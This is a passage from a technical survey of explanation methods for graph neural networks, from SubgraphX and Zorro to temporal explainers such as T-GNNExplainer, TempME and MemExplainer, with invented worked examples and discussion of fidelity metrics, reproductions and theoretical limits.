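Fid+ favors SubgraphX, whose score also rewards subgraphs that lower the model's output when removed, across many contexts. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for subgraphs that are sufficient for the prediction, which Fid− measures, but the paper does not report Fid−. In the invented molecule, a mask method that correctly returned A alone would get a Fid+ of 0.04.

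### Replication, and the cost on larger graphs

Yuan and colleagues called SubgraphX's computing time reasonable but didn't define "reasonable". Mahlau, Berg and Kayser (2023), in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, set the limit at ten times GNNExplainer's time and found that SubgraphX took about seven times as long. Using their own implementation, they confirmed SubgraphX's advantage in fidelity on MUTAG and found that it also outperformed GNNExplainer on Karate Club, a small social network that the original paper hadn't used. Because of limited computing resources, they ran the experiments on a smaller scale, so the replication supports the claims for small graphs and leaves several of the original datasets untested.

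The number of search paths and the number of samples affected the results most, and raising either one improved fidelity but increased computing time. Mahlau and colleagues also report that starting the search greedily and using fidelity as the score significantly improved fidelity and speed. Part of the fidelity gain is expected because the modified search optimizes the quantity that the test measures.

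Whether SubgraphX stays within ten times GNNExplainer's time depends on which GNNExplainer timing is used. The 2021 comparison reports 16.2 seconds for GNNExplainer, about 40 times the 0.41 seconds per molecule that Luo and colleagues measured. Hardware and settings differ between the two papers, but ten times the faster timing is 4.1 seconds, far below SubgraphX's 77.8 seconds.

The search is slow because it runs the target model many times. Reducing a 25-atom molecule to five atoms, one at a time, with at most 12 options per step, can require scoring 219 subgraphs. With 100 samples per score and two runs per sample, the first path alone takes up to 43,800 runs. GNNExplainer, by comparison, takes 100 to 300 rounds of optimization. Later paths can reuse the scores they share with earlier ones. Starting from 100 nodes, the first path takes up to about 224,000 runs, each on a larger graph.

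Funke and colleagues timed the explainers on a version of BA-Community in which a node's computation graph has roughly 100 nodes. SubgraphX took 4,895 seconds (about 82 minutes) per explanation, about 16,000 times as long as GNNExplainer, which took 0.30 seconds. The claim that SubgraphX runs in a reasonable time therefore doesn't carry over from small molecules to larger neighbourhoods. Funke and colleagues left SubgraphX out of their tests on real citation networks because of its running time.

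### Zorro: building an explanation from nothing

Funke and colleagues' own method, Zorro, searches in the opposite direction. It starts with an empty explanation and adds one node or one node feature at a time:

1. Keep the selected values fixed and replace all the others with random values from the dataset.
2. Run the model on 100 such inputs and record the share that keep the original label.
3. Add the node or feature that raises this share the most. After an initial ranking of all the candidates, Zorro tests only the ten best nodes and the ten best features at each step.
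4. Stop when the share passes a threshold, which was 0.85 or 0.98 in the experiments.

Zorro's threshold directly requires an explanation to be sufficient, whereas SubgraphX returns its best candidate even if that candidate doesn't preserve the label. Zorro's random values also make it harder for an explanation to pass by luck. In an example from the paper, a model returns class 1 whenever the features of four nodes add up to at least zero. An empty explanation contains no information, but it still preserves class 1 if zeros replace all the features. It fails for many other replacement values.

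The choice of replacement values still affects the result. On the CiteSeer citation network with one architecture, Zorro's explanations at the lower threshold kept the label in 87 percent of random replacements. When the replacement values were all zero, the explanations kept the label for only 77 percent of the nodes.

Zorro can also set aside the parts it has selected and search again among the rest. In the nitro-group molecule, this would return A and then B, showing the user that two separate explanations exist. SubgraphX and the mask methods don't show this. On the synthetic dataset, 90 to 95 percent of the nodes that Zorro selected belonged to the correct motif, compared with 72 percent for SubgraphX, and an explanation took 7 to 15 seconds. A simple gradient method reached 87 percent in 0.01 seconds, so this test gives little reason to spend the extra time on a search.

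Building up an explanation greedily, as Zorro does, can also miss parts of a molecule that matter only in combination. If a model predicts "mutagenic" only when both nitro groups are present, adding either one to an empty explanation changes nothing, so Zorro can't distinguish it from an irrelevant atom. Random replacement helps only if it happens to supply the other group. SubgraphX starts from the full molecule, where removing either group changes the prediction.

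### What search gains over learned masks

The main trade is computing time for answers that need no threshold.

| | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX | Zorro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a new explanation | 100–300 rounds of optimization | one model run, after training | often tens of thousands of model runs | thousands of model runs or more |
| Needs access to the model's internals | yes | yes | no | no |
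| Parts while being scored | partly present | partly present (in training) | present or absent | present or absent |
| Connected result | only for node predictions | not guaranteed | always | not guaranteed |

A search either includes a part of the graph or leaves it out, so it avoids the thresholding step at which a soft mask can lose weak but useful edges. But SubgraphX only sets the features of excluded nodes to zero and leaves the nodes in the graph, so its explanations also need a separate check that the subgraph alone is enough to produce the prediction.

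Requiring explanations to be connected makes them easier to read, but the requirement doesn't come from the model. It suits predictions for single nodes better than graph classification, where the correct explanation may consist of several separate pieces. For a node's prediction, DIG aims to keep the piece that contains the node, even if another piece is larger.

Mask-based and search-based methods both account for interactions within the graph to some extent. GNNExplainer runs the model on all the weighted edges at once, so the gradient for one edge depends on the others, but the result is still a separate weight for each edge. SubgraphX scores each candidate subgraph as a unit, so it counts effects that appear only when the subgraph's nodes are present together.

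### SeeExplainer: scoring groups of edges

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, try to capture such joint effects without a long search. They argue that a nitro group loses its meaning if an explainer scores its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds separately, and that the group's contribution can exceed the sum of the bonds' separate contributions. They inaccurately count SubgraphX, which scores whole subgraphs, among the methods that perturb single edges.

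SeeExplainer first divides a graph with n nodes into about √n clusters around its best-connected nodes. It splits a cluster if the two halves' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the ratio for the whole cluster. It then removes each cluster, and each edge between clusters, from the full graph and records the drop in the model's output. The explanation consists of the clusters and connecting edges whose removal causes a larger drop than the average for a single edge. This takes one model run per edge to find the average, plus one for each cluster and each connecting edge. A typical molecule therefore needs fewer than 100 runs.

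The paper scores explanations by Fid+ minus Fid−. SeeExplainer scored highest on all ten datasets with both architectures. On Mutagenicity, it scored 78.6 percentage points, against 55.6 for the next-best method. SubgraphX was not among the baselines. The comparison also doesn't hold explanation size equal. SeeExplainer has no size setting, and its score was practically identical at all five sparsity levels used in the comparison. Larger explanations have an advantage on this measure. In the nitro-group molecule, the full graph scores 0.90, A+B 0.84 and A alone −0.01.

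The clusters also depend only on the graph's structure, not on the atoms' elements or the target model. A nitro group that forms its own cluster stays whole, because its ratio is 2/3 and splitting it gives at most 1/2. A six-atom carbon ring on its own has a ratio of 1, but two three-atom halves add up to 4/3, so the rule cuts the ring in two even if the model treats it as a unit. If A and B fall into different clusters, SeeExplainer records a drop of 0.04 for each and never tests removing both, which would lower the output by 0.85.

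## Explaining predictions from event histories: T-GNNExplainer

The explainers described so far assume that the graph stays fixed. A messaging or payment network keeps growing, and a model's prediction may depend on when earlier messages or payments took place. Qu, Gomm and Färber (2024), in *Greedy and CoDy*, distinguish two common forms of such temporal graphs. A discrete-time graph is a series of snapshots, each a static graph covering one interval, such as a week. A continuous-time graph is a list of timestamped events. An event usually adds an edge, but it can also delete one, or add or remove a node.

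Snapshots are simpler to handle than event lists but lose detail. If Ann writes to Ben on Monday and Ben writes to Cal on Thursday, a weekly snapshot contains both edges but not their order, so it can't show whether Ann's message could have prompted Ben's. Explainers for models that take snapshots as input typically compute importance scores within each snapshot and then aggregate them. T-GNNExplainer explains models that take event lists as input.

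### How TGAT and TGN predict a link

These models usually predict future links. The target model receives all the events up to some time, plus a proposed new event (the target event), and returns a logit. A logit is a real number that the sigmoid function converts into a probability. In Qu and colleagues' setup, a logit of zero or more means that the model predicts the event will happen.

In this invented example, the target event is a message between Ann and Ben on day 20, and the history contains four events.

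| Event | Who | Day | Days before the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ann and Ben | 3 | 17 |
| e2 | Ann and Ben | 12 | 8 |
| e3 | Ben and Cal | 15 | 5 |
| e4 | Ann and Dee | 18 | 2 |

Temporal explainers are often applied to two models from 2020, TGAT and TGN. TGAT computes a vector for Ann on day 20 from her recent events, e1, e2 and e4. Each event contributes the other person's vector, any features of the event, and an encoding of the time since it happened. An attention mechanism gives each event a relevance score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The model combines the weighted sum of the contributions with Ann's own features. A second layer repeats the process with the other people's earlier events, so Ben's contribution through e2 reflects what he had done before day 12. The model computes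 Ben's vector for day 20 in the same way, and a small network turns the two vectors into a logit.

TGN can use the same kind of attention, but it also keeps a memory vector for each node and updates it whenever the node takes part in an event. Suppose the memory is a single number, and each update averages the old value with the value of the new event. If Ann starts at 0 and has events worth 4 and then 8, her memory becomes 2 and then 5. If the events happen in the reverse order, it becomes 4 after the first event and is still 4 after the second. The real update is a learned function, but it also depends on the order of events. The memory can carry information from events too old for the attention step to include.

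### Why a static edge mask fits badly

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer assign one weight to each edge. In a temporal graph, the same two nodes can interact many times. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks* (Seo et al., 2024) points out that these events may differ in importance depending on when they occurred. If one message passed between Ann and Ben on day 3 and another on day 12, a single edge weight can't show that the model relied on the second and not the first.

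Giving every event its own weight solves only part of the problem. PGExplainer scores an edge from the embeddings of its two endpoints, so if each person has one embedding, e1 and e2 would always receive the same score. To tell them apart, a scoring network for events also needs their times as input.

The number of candidates also grows with the history. If a two-layer model reads 20 recent events for each person at each layer, a single prediction can draw on 2 × (20 + 20 × 20) = 840 events. Even a short list has many subsets to search, with 593,775 ways to choose six events out of 30 and about 50 million ways to choose six out of 60.

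### The objective

Xia, Lai and colleagues introduced T-GNNExplainer in *Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* (ICLR 2023). To their knowledge, it was the first explainer designed for temporal graph models. Given a target event, it looks for a subset of earlier events that led to the model's prediction.

Chen and Ying (2023), in *TempME*, write the task in the form that they share with Xia and colleagues:

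maximize I(Y; R) subject to |R| ≤ K

Y is the model's yes-or-no prediction for the target event, R is the set of events in the explanation, and K is the largest number of events allowed. This is GNNExplainer's mutual-information objective with events in place of edges, and in practice the cross-entropy, −log P(Y | R), again replaces it.

Scoring a subset this way takes one run of the target model, while SubgraphX's sampled Shapley values take 200 runs per subset. A search that scores subsets directly can therefore examine far more of them in the same time. But the score measures only the subset's effect on its own, not in combination with other events.

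### The navigator and the explorer

T-GNNExplainer, which Qu and colleagues describe as an adaptation of SubgraphX, has two parts, an explorer and a navigator. The explorer runs a Monte Carlo tree search over sets of events. The navigator is a small MLP that estimates how important each candidate event is to the target event. Xia and colleagues train it in advance in the same way as PGExplainer, with weights on events instead of edges, so it can score the candidates for a new target without retraining. The explorer uses the navigator's scores to decide which parts of the search to try first.

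According to *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026), the explorer starts with a fixed number of the most recent events near the target. It then removes events one at a time until a specified number remain. The limits on time and distance make the search feasible, but they exclude older events from the explanation, even if one of them decided the prediction.

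The 2026 paper describes a target size for the explanation, while Qu and colleagues write that T-GNNExplainer determines the size by itself. Both descriptions can be true of the same search, because it also scores larger subsets on its way down to the target size and can return whichever subset scored best.

### A search with four events

Suppose the target model starts the logit for Ann and Ben at −2 and adds 3 if e2 is present. If e2 is absent but e1 is present, it adds 2.6 instead, because an older message between the two is almost as strong evidence. It adds 1.5 for e3 and subtracts 0.5 for e4. The full history gives −2 + 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, so the model predicts a message, with a probability of 0.88.

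Let the navigator's scores be 0.8 for e1, 0.9 for e2, 0.6 for e3 and 0.1 for e4. It gives both messages between Ann and Ben high scores because it considers each candidate separately, and each would be valuable without the other. With a target size of two events, a search could go like this:

1. The explorer starts with all four events. The navigator ranks e4 lowest, so the explorer removes it first, and the logit rises to 2.5.
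2. Among the remaining events, e3 has the lowest score. Removing it leaves e1 and e2, and the logit falls to 1.0. This ends the first path.
3. On the second path, the explorer returns to e1, e2 and e3. Like SubgraphX, it balances how well a move has done against how seldom it has tried that move. Removing e3 did poorly, so it tries the next event in the navigator's ranking, e1. This leaves e2 and e3, with a logit of 2.5.
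4. On the third path, it removes e2 instead and gets 2.1.

The search returns e2 and e3, with a cross-entropy of 0.08, compared with 0.31 for e1 and e2. Picking the two events with the highest navigator scores would have given e1 and e2, two messages that give the model almost the same information. PGExplainer has the same limitation when it ranks edges and keeps the top k, as with the two nitro groups. Search corrects this by running the model on combinations of events.

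With only six possible pairs, a user could test them all without a navigator. With 30 candidates and a target of six, each path takes 24 removals, so 500 paths take at most 12,000 model runs if the search scores every subset along the way. Those runs cover a small fraction of the possible subsets, so the order in which the explorer tries them matters a great deal. A good navigator directs the runs to promising subsets. But if it wrongly gives e3 the lowest score, the early paths all discard e3, and a search with few paths may never try keeping it.

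### Fidelity and the area under the curve

Work on temporal explainers usually measures fidelity as a signed change in the logit. Writing f(G) for the logit on the full history and f(R) for the logit on the explanation alone:

Fid = f(R) − f(G) if the model predicts the link

Fid = f(G) − f(R) if it predicts no link

Higher scores are better. In the example, e2 and e3 score 2.5 − 2.0 = +0.5, while e1 and e2 score −1.0. Apart from its scale, this measure is Fid− with the sign reversed. It has no counterpart to Fid+, because it never removes the explanation. Without e2 and e3, the model still has e1 and e4 and returns a logit of 0.1, so it still predicts a message. The fidelity of +0.5 therefore doesn't show that the pair, though sufficient for the prediction, is not necessary.

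Logit changes of the same size can also correspond to very different changes in probability. A rise from 6 to 8 counts as +2, but the probability rises only from 0.998 to 0.9997. A fall from 1 to −1 counts as −2 and reverses the prediction. These two results average to zero, the same as for two explanations that reproduce the model's output exactly.

Xia and colleagues compare explainers across explanation sizes by the area under the fidelity-sparsity curve (AUFSC). The curve plots fidelity against the share of candidate events that the explanation keeps, and any area below zero counts as negative. The next table uses this measure on the four-event example to compare the navigator's ranking alone, a complete search for the best subset of each size, and PBONE, a baseline that ranks events by how far the logit falls when each one is removed individually from the full history.

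| Events kept | Navigator alone | PBONE | Complete search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | −1.0 (e2) | −2.5 (e3) | −1.0 (e2) |
| 2 | −1.0 (e1, e2) | +0.5 (e2, e3) | +0.5 (e2, e3) |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Area | −0.875 | −0.875 | −0.50 |

The navigator and PBONE have equal areas but fail at different explanation sizes. PBONE ranks e2 below e3 because removing e2 changes the prediction little when e1 can replace it, so the single event it ranks highest doesn't preserve the prediction. The navigator ranks the right event first, but its top two events carry the same information. Comparing areas doesn't reveal this difference, which matters to someone who wants an explanation of a particular size.

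The area also depends on where the curve starts. If the evaluator leaves out the empty explanation and starts at one event, the areas become −0.25 for the navigator and +0.125 for the search. Their ranking is unchanged, but a percentage improvement that looked sensible before (from −0.875 to −0.50, or 43 percent) means little when one area is negative and the other positive.

### The 2023 results

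The original experiments used TGAT and TGN as target models, with two real datasets (Wikipedia page edits and Reddit posts) and two synthetic ones. The baselines were the target model's attention weights, PBONE, and a version of PGExplainer adapted to events. Xia and colleagues report an improvement of up to about 50 percent in AUFSC. This is the largest gain rather than a typical one, and because it is a percentage of an area, it has the difficulty just described. A ranking on each dataset, together with the areas themselves, is easier to interpret.

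T-GNNExplainer thus uses PGExplainer both as a baseline and as the model for its navigator. Comparing T-GNNExplainer with the baseline could show how much search adds to learned scores, but only if the two scoring networks have the same inputs and training. Otherwise, a better result for T-GNNExplainer could come from a better navigator as well as from the search. PGExplainer remains a reference point for temporal graphs, and *ST-TGExplainer* (2026) describes it alongside T-GNNExplainer and newer explainers.

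### Two reproductions

Two groups published reproductions of T-GNNExplainer in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Hamar, Krastev and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, confirmed that it outperforms the other baselines on nearly all datasets and metrics. Ghasemi, Isaicu and colleagues (2024), in their *Reproducibility Study* of the same work, found that it was best on only some metrics and that every result was weaker than the original paper claimed. They still concluded that the paper broadly holds up.

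Ghasemi and colleagues used the original code with minor adjustments and kept the original model specifications and settings, so a different implementation is unlikely to explain the weaker results. They also added a new dataset, MOOC. T-GNNExplainer's performance varied between target models, and it performed well only with precise dataset specifications. A user with a new model or new data therefore has less reason to expect the published gains.

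They also found that simpler methods such as PBONE could offer competitive results with less computation. PBONE needs one model run for the full history and one for each candidate event, so 30 candidates take 31 runs. It still found the best pair in the four-event example, which suggests why its results can be competitive. Removing events one at a time misleads when several events can replace one another, but if most predictions in a dataset depend on a few events with no substitutes, a search can improve little on PBONE's choice.

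Hamar and colleagues also tried a different type of navigator, and their results suggest that the navigator helps steer the search, as it was designed to. They report that T-GNNExplainer can find the exact set of influential events. This is stronger evidence than a high fidelity score, because a subset can score well without containing the events that mattered, but the test requires a case where the influential events are already known. They also measured how two of the method's settings trade running time against fidelity. Users face this tradeoff for every explanation, because the method still has to search after the navigator is trained.

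The reproductions support the claim that T-GNNExplainer works well on the original benchmarks, but how much better it is than other methods remains uncertain. PBONE is a sensible method to try first when explaining a new model. If it finds a small set of events that preserves the prediction, a longer search can only make that set smaller or raise its score.

### What it means to remove an event

Both the search and the fidelity score assume that running the model on a subset of events shows what the model does without the others. How far this holds depends on how the model handles missing events.

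*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a two-layer TGAT model was trained to predict the absolute time of an interaction in a synthetic dataset where the time between events was always 1. The model should have failed because TGAT uses only differences in time, but it was highly accurate on both training and test data. It succeeded because the attention mechanism in this implementation fills empty places with "non-existent" events whose features and timestamps are all zero. At time t, such an event appears to lie t − 1 steps away, which reveals the absolute time.

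An explainer that removes events may create more of these empty places. The model's output on a small subset of events can then reflect the padding as well as the remaining events. This effect is likely to be greatest for the smallest explanations, which users want most. It is a temporal form of the distribution shift that affects masked molecules.

TGN's memory can also carry information from events that an explainer hides. In the earlier example, Ann's memory reached 5 after events worth 4 and 8. If an explainer hides the first event from the attention step but leaves the memory alone, the model still receives the value 5, which partly reflects the hidden event. Removing the event properly means replaying the history without it, which gives a memory of 4. A replay takes more computation as the history grows, and a search would have to repeat it for each subset of events. *Explaining Temporal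 Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* criticizes existing explainers, including T-GNNExplainer, for focusing on the modules that compute embeddings and turn them into predictions while overlooking the module that typically captures long-term dependencies.

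## Other temporal explainers: motifs, generated subgraphs and memory

T-GNNExplainer runs a new search for every prediction, and it can return any set of candidate events, however scattered. Most later explainers replace the search with a trained network or a backward pass through the target model. Some also restrict which events can appear together.

Like PGExplainer, HTGExplainer uses a shared scoring network, but it adds embeddings of time and edge type to handle temporal graphs with several kinds of nodes and edges. Two messages between Ann and Ben can therefore get different scores because they have different dates.

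### Scoring motifs: TempME

*TempME* scores temporal motifs, which are small connected patterns of events. One example is triadic closure, in which two people who share a friend come into contact. Chen and Ying, who designed the method, argue that an explanation is easier to understand if its events lie close together in time and in the graph.

To explain a predicted message between Ann and Ben, TempME samples motifs around each of them by moving backwards in time:

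1. Start with one of the two people.
2. Pick a random earlier event that involves this person, and add the other participant.
3. Pick a still earlier event that involves anyone added so far, and repeat until the motif reaches its maximum length. A second limit caps the number of people.

In the four-event example, Ann and Ben had contact on days 3 and 12, Ben and Cal on day 15, and Ann and Dee on day 18. Starting from Ben, the sampler can pick the day 15 event and then the day 12 event, the same two that T-GNNExplainer's search selected. No single motif can contain both the event with Cal and the event with Dee, because the events that connect them are older than both. An explanation can still include both by combining a motif that starts from Ann with one that starts from Ben.

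A small GNN turns each motif into a vector, and an MLP converts the vector into a probability of keeping the motif. Training uses the same smooth sampling as PGExplainer, with motifs in place of edges. The trained network explains new predictions without a search. Each explanation consists of all the events in the motifs the network keeps.

The training objective is an information bottleneck, so it penalizes the information that explanations contain about the full history. Chen and Ying measure this information using a randomized version of the network, because they consider a pattern significant if it occurs much more or less often than it would by chance. This comparison describes the data rather than the target model, so a pattern's frequency relative to chance doesn't show whether the model uses it. Only the part of the objective that depends on the model's output ties the explanation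 to the model.

Chen and Ying report gains of up to 8.21 percent in explanation accuracy across six datasets. They also used the motifs to improve the target models, raising average precision in link prediction by up to 22.96 percent. This shows that motifs help to predict links, but not that the original models already used them; a large gain suggests, if anything, that the models had missed some of that information. *Generating Counterfactual Temporal Motifs* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses motifs for counterfactual explanations instead.

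### Building the explanation into the predictor: TGIB

Temporal graphs keep changing, so users have to regularly retrain both the target model and T-GNNExplainer's navigator. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TGIB, which avoids the second training step by predicting links and explaining its predictions at the same time.

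TGIB compares the vector of each past event with that of the target event, taking into account the time between them, and computes the probability that the past event is important. Like GSAT, it injects randomness according to these probabilities and predicts from what remains. Training minimizes

L = L_cls + β · L_MI

where L_cls is the error in predicting whether the target event occurs, L_MI penalizes the information that the selected events retain, and β sets the balance.

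The label in L_cls is the actual outcome rather than an existing model's output, so TGIB explains its own predictor and can't explain a TGAT or TGN model that is already in use. Seo and colleagues report that TGIB predicts links better than existing models and that its explanations score higher than those of existing explainers across a range of sizes. The second comparison is hard to interpret because the models differ as well as the explanations. A predictor trained on incomplete histories should be more likely to keep its prediction when an evaluator removes events.

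### Generating a subgraph step by step: GRExplainer

Explainers for snapshot models developed separately from those for event models. For example, in *An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, He, Vu and colleagues (2022) use a probabilistic graphical model to explain predictions from a time series on a graph. This graphical model shows how variables depend on one another during a period. They applied the method to a road network.

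*GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) covers both event and snapshot models by converting the input into an ordered list of nodes. The order follows the timestamps for event models and a breadth-first search for snapshots, which lists a starting node, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) goes through the list one node at a time, carrying forward a summary of what it has processed. At each node, a second RNN estimates the probability of an edge to each of the last M nodes. GRExplainer then keeps the selected edges that exist in the actual graph. Limiting the comparison to M nodes saves time. With 100 nodes and M = 10, the network considers about 1,000 pairs instead of 4,950. The size of the largest layer determines how large M has to be, because in breadth-first order a node's earlier neighbours all lie in its own layer or the one before.

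Generating edges in sequence also lets the probability of each edge depend on the edges already chosen, an advantage that Li and colleagues don't emphasize. If the explanation is either the path a–b–c or the path a–d–c, the generator can include a–b and then raise the probability of b–c while lowering those of a–d and d–c. PGExplainer can't do this because it samples each edge independently. Generating edges in sequence also encourages connected explanations, although the formula allows a new node to have no edge to the earlier ones.

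The published loss is

L = λ_size · ΣA_sub − λ_weight · |ŷ − y|

where A_sub records the edges of the explanation, ŷ is the target model's prediction on the explanation and y is its prediction on the full graph. With positive coefficients, minimizing this formula would reward explanations that change the prediction. Li and colleagues describe the opposite aim, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

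### One event, two routes to the output

In TGN, a past event can influence a prediction both by changing the nodes' memories and through the attention step, which reads recent events. In the earlier example, Ann's memory started at 0. Averaging it with an event worth 4 gave 2, and averaging that with an event worth 8 gave 5. Suppose the attention step reads only the latest event and adds 1.0 to the model's logit, and the memory adds 0.4 times its value. The logit is then 0.4 × 5 + 1.0 = 3.0.

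The first event contributes 1 to the final memory of 5, after two updates each halved its contribution, and the second event contributes 4. Multiplying each contribution by 0.4 gives that event's share of the logit.

| Event | Through memory | Through the attention step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (worth 4) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Second (worth 8) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

An explainer that masks events only in the attention step measures only the 1.0 contributed through attention. It assigns no importance to the first event and understates the importance of the second, even though two-thirds of the logit came through memory.

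Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, trace both routes with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a decomposition method. LRP works backwards from the output, and at each step it gives each input a share of the score in proportion to its part of the weighted sum. The invented update is linear, so the shares in the table follow this rule exactly. TGN's learned updates are nonlinear, so its shares depend on the rules LRP uses for each kind of operation.

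Event relevance (ER) adds up everything that passes through the messages an event sends to memory, plus what the event contributes directly to the later embedding step. A message to one person's memory also carries the other person's memory. If Ben infects Ann, the contact matters mainly because Ben was already ill, which his memory records but the contact's features don't. A variant of ER that counts only the event's own features therefore misses the effect of Ben's illness.

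To test the difference, Xiong and colleagues simulated a disease among 500 people with 20 contacts per time step. A contact between an infected and a healthy person transmitted the disease with probability 0.1 if both wore masks and 0.9 otherwise. The target model was about 82 percent accurate at predicting who was infected, and the best possible accuracy was about 84 percent. The explainers had to recover a chain of contacts from an initial case to the person in question. A second test used social networks in which a house-shaped group of contacts counted as an attacker if it formed within seven time steps. Both scores in the table are averages over explanations of different sizes, and a perfect score is 1.

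| Method | Infection chain recovered | Precision on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 0.844 | 0.874 |
| ER, event features only | 0.563 | 0.726 |
| ER, embedding route only | 0.104 | not applicable |
| Occlusion (remove one event at a time) | 0.352 | 0.714 |
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.055 | 0.237 |
| T-GNNExplainer, also perturbing memory | 0.021 | 0.265 |

The drop from 0.844 to 0.104 when ER loses the memory route is strong evidence that memory carried the infection chains. But lack of access to memory doesn't fully explain T-GNNExplainer's low scores. Xiong and colleagues gave one version of T-GNNExplainer access to memory, and it did no better on infections and only slightly better on attackers. That version had no navigator, which they say only saves time. But when the number of search paths is limited, poor guidance can also lead to worse explanations.

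The attacker test is also an extreme case. Its target model predicts directly from the memories, without a further embedding step, so an explainer that holds memory fixed can change almost nothing that affects the prediction. Occlusion did nearly as well as ER when a network contained a single attacker, but tended to fail when there were several. Removing an event from one attacker doesn't change the prediction if another remains, just as removing one nitro group left the invented molecule "mutagenic".

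The third test used ICEWS18, a dataset of 468,558 political events from 2018, where the model predicts the type of event that will happen between two parties. For a United Nations appeal to the Polish legislature in March, ER highlighted events from up to 80 days earlier, including demonstrations by Polish citizens and an accusation by the European Commission. T-GNNExplainer's top ten events were all from the previous two days. The older events explain the appeal more plausibly, but that doesn't show that the model relied on them. ER scored well above the simple gradient baseline in a test that removes the highest-ranked events (0.098 vs. 0.003), but slightly below it in the activation test (0.173 vs. 0.198). An explanation took about 20 minutes, while occlusion would have taken an estimated 325 days to score every event.

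Because the same information can pass through several events in a chain, ER credits each of them for it. This helps find the chain, but the scores can't be read as separate shares of the output. Scoring events one by one still sometimes fails. In one infection example, ER gave a negative score to one of the three contacts in the true chain. When Xiong and colleagues measured the information passing through three events jointly, the true chain ranked first.

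### Dividing the logit among past events: MemExplainer

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking*, also use LRP, but their method, MemExplainer, divides the logit among the events so that the contributions add up to it. One tree traces the output to recent events and node memories, and a second traces each memory back through its updates. At each update, MemExplainer splits the credit among the node's old memory, the other node's old memory, the event's features and the time since the event, then traces the two memory shares back to earlier updates. The method resembles the features-only version of ER, so it may give little credit to an event that only relays information.

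MemExplainer looks for a set of events of a given size whose summed contributions give a probability close to the original, rather than simply selecting the largest contributions. Suppose four events contribute 3, 1.5, −0.5 and −2 to a logit of 2, which is a probability of 0.88. The two largest add up to 4.5, or a probability of 0.99, which overstates the model's confidence. For a set of two events, MemExplainer would choose 3 and −0.5, which add up to 2.5, or 0.92.

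These sums come from the model's run on the full history. If the user removes the other events, the contributions of the remaining ones can change, because attention weights must add up to 1 and each memory update depends on the previous value. The selected events might therefore not produce a logit of 2.5. Even when a set of contributions accounts for the whole output, the user needs to replay the selected events through both the memory and the attention step to check that they are sufficient to produce it.

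Liu and colleagues report that MemExplainer preserved predictions better than T-GNNExplainer, TempME, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on all nine datasets tested. Its lead over the second-best method was statistically significant in 74 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the measure. On two datasets, tracing memory further back improved the explanations at first and then made them worse, and on two others shallow trees worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to deeper trees offering more events to choose from. Errors in LRP's shares may also accumulate over many updates, which would make the credit given to old events less reliable.

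### What changing the input cannot reveal

ER and MemExplainer need access to the model's internals. *On the Limit of Explaining Black-box Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Vu and Thai, 2022) proves that explainers that only change the input and observe the output can't uncover some facts about a model's computation. The proofs use two models that compute the same outputs in different ways. An explainer that receives identical responses from both can't tell which one it is explaining.

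The first pair of models works on a square of four nodes, in which nodes 2 and 4 both connect node 3 to node 1. Node 1 has to output the largest positive value that node 3 has received so far. One model passes this value through node 2, and the other passes it through node 4. In both, node j sends the message

max(0, r_j − s_j)

where r_j is the value it received and s_j is a constant that works as a switch. With s_j = 0, the node passes on everything. With s_j = 10, it blocks any value up to 10. Node 1 compares the arriving value a with its stored value b and keeps the larger one, which a network can compute as (a + b + |a − b|)/2.

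If node 3 receives 7 and then 4, node 1 outputs 7 in both models. The two models also agree on every other input within the bound of 10, so changing node features can't show which path the value took. A value of 12 would leak through the blocked node, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Vu and Thai argue that training can make this bound arbitrarily large. Explainers that mask features by moving them towards zero also stay within the bound if the original features do.

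Removing edges would solve this problem, since cutting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 suppresses only the first model's output. But Vu and Thai show that when a node takes the maximum of its incoming messages, removing edges can't identify all the nodes that contributed.

Their last result is that even an explainer that changes both node features and edges can't always identify which nodes carry information from one time step to the next. Suppose node a receives a value at each step, and node b outputs the largest so far. In one model, a stores the maximum and sends it to b. In another, a sends only the current value and b stores the maximum. Changing a's inputs has the same effect on both models, and deleting the edge removes the output of both. An explainer could correctly report that a's input and the edge between a and b matter, but not determine which node stores the maximum.

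Vu and Thai define the correct explanation as the smallest dynamic Bayesian network (a diagram of dependencies between variables over time) that represents all the messages nodes send. Their results depend on this definition, and on the assumptions that such a network exists and that the graph's edges stay the same at every time step. In the invented pair, an explainer that could remove the edge at just one step would distinguish the two models, because only the first could still deliver the value later. The result about time therefore doesn't necessarily apply to event models, where an explainer can remove a single interaction.

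The theorems show that these explainers fail for some models, but not that typical trained models are among them. *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, a version published in 2023, reports experiments in which failures can occur frequently on synthetic and real data. Both versions classify GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as black-box methods. This is debatable, since GNNExplainer uses gradients and PGExplainer uses embeddings, and gradients and embeddings can both contain information that the outputs lack.

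A factual explanation can still be correct. "Node 3's value is sufficient" is true of both models on the square, but the theorems show that it can't be read as a description of the route the value took.

### Shapley values that exposed a fault

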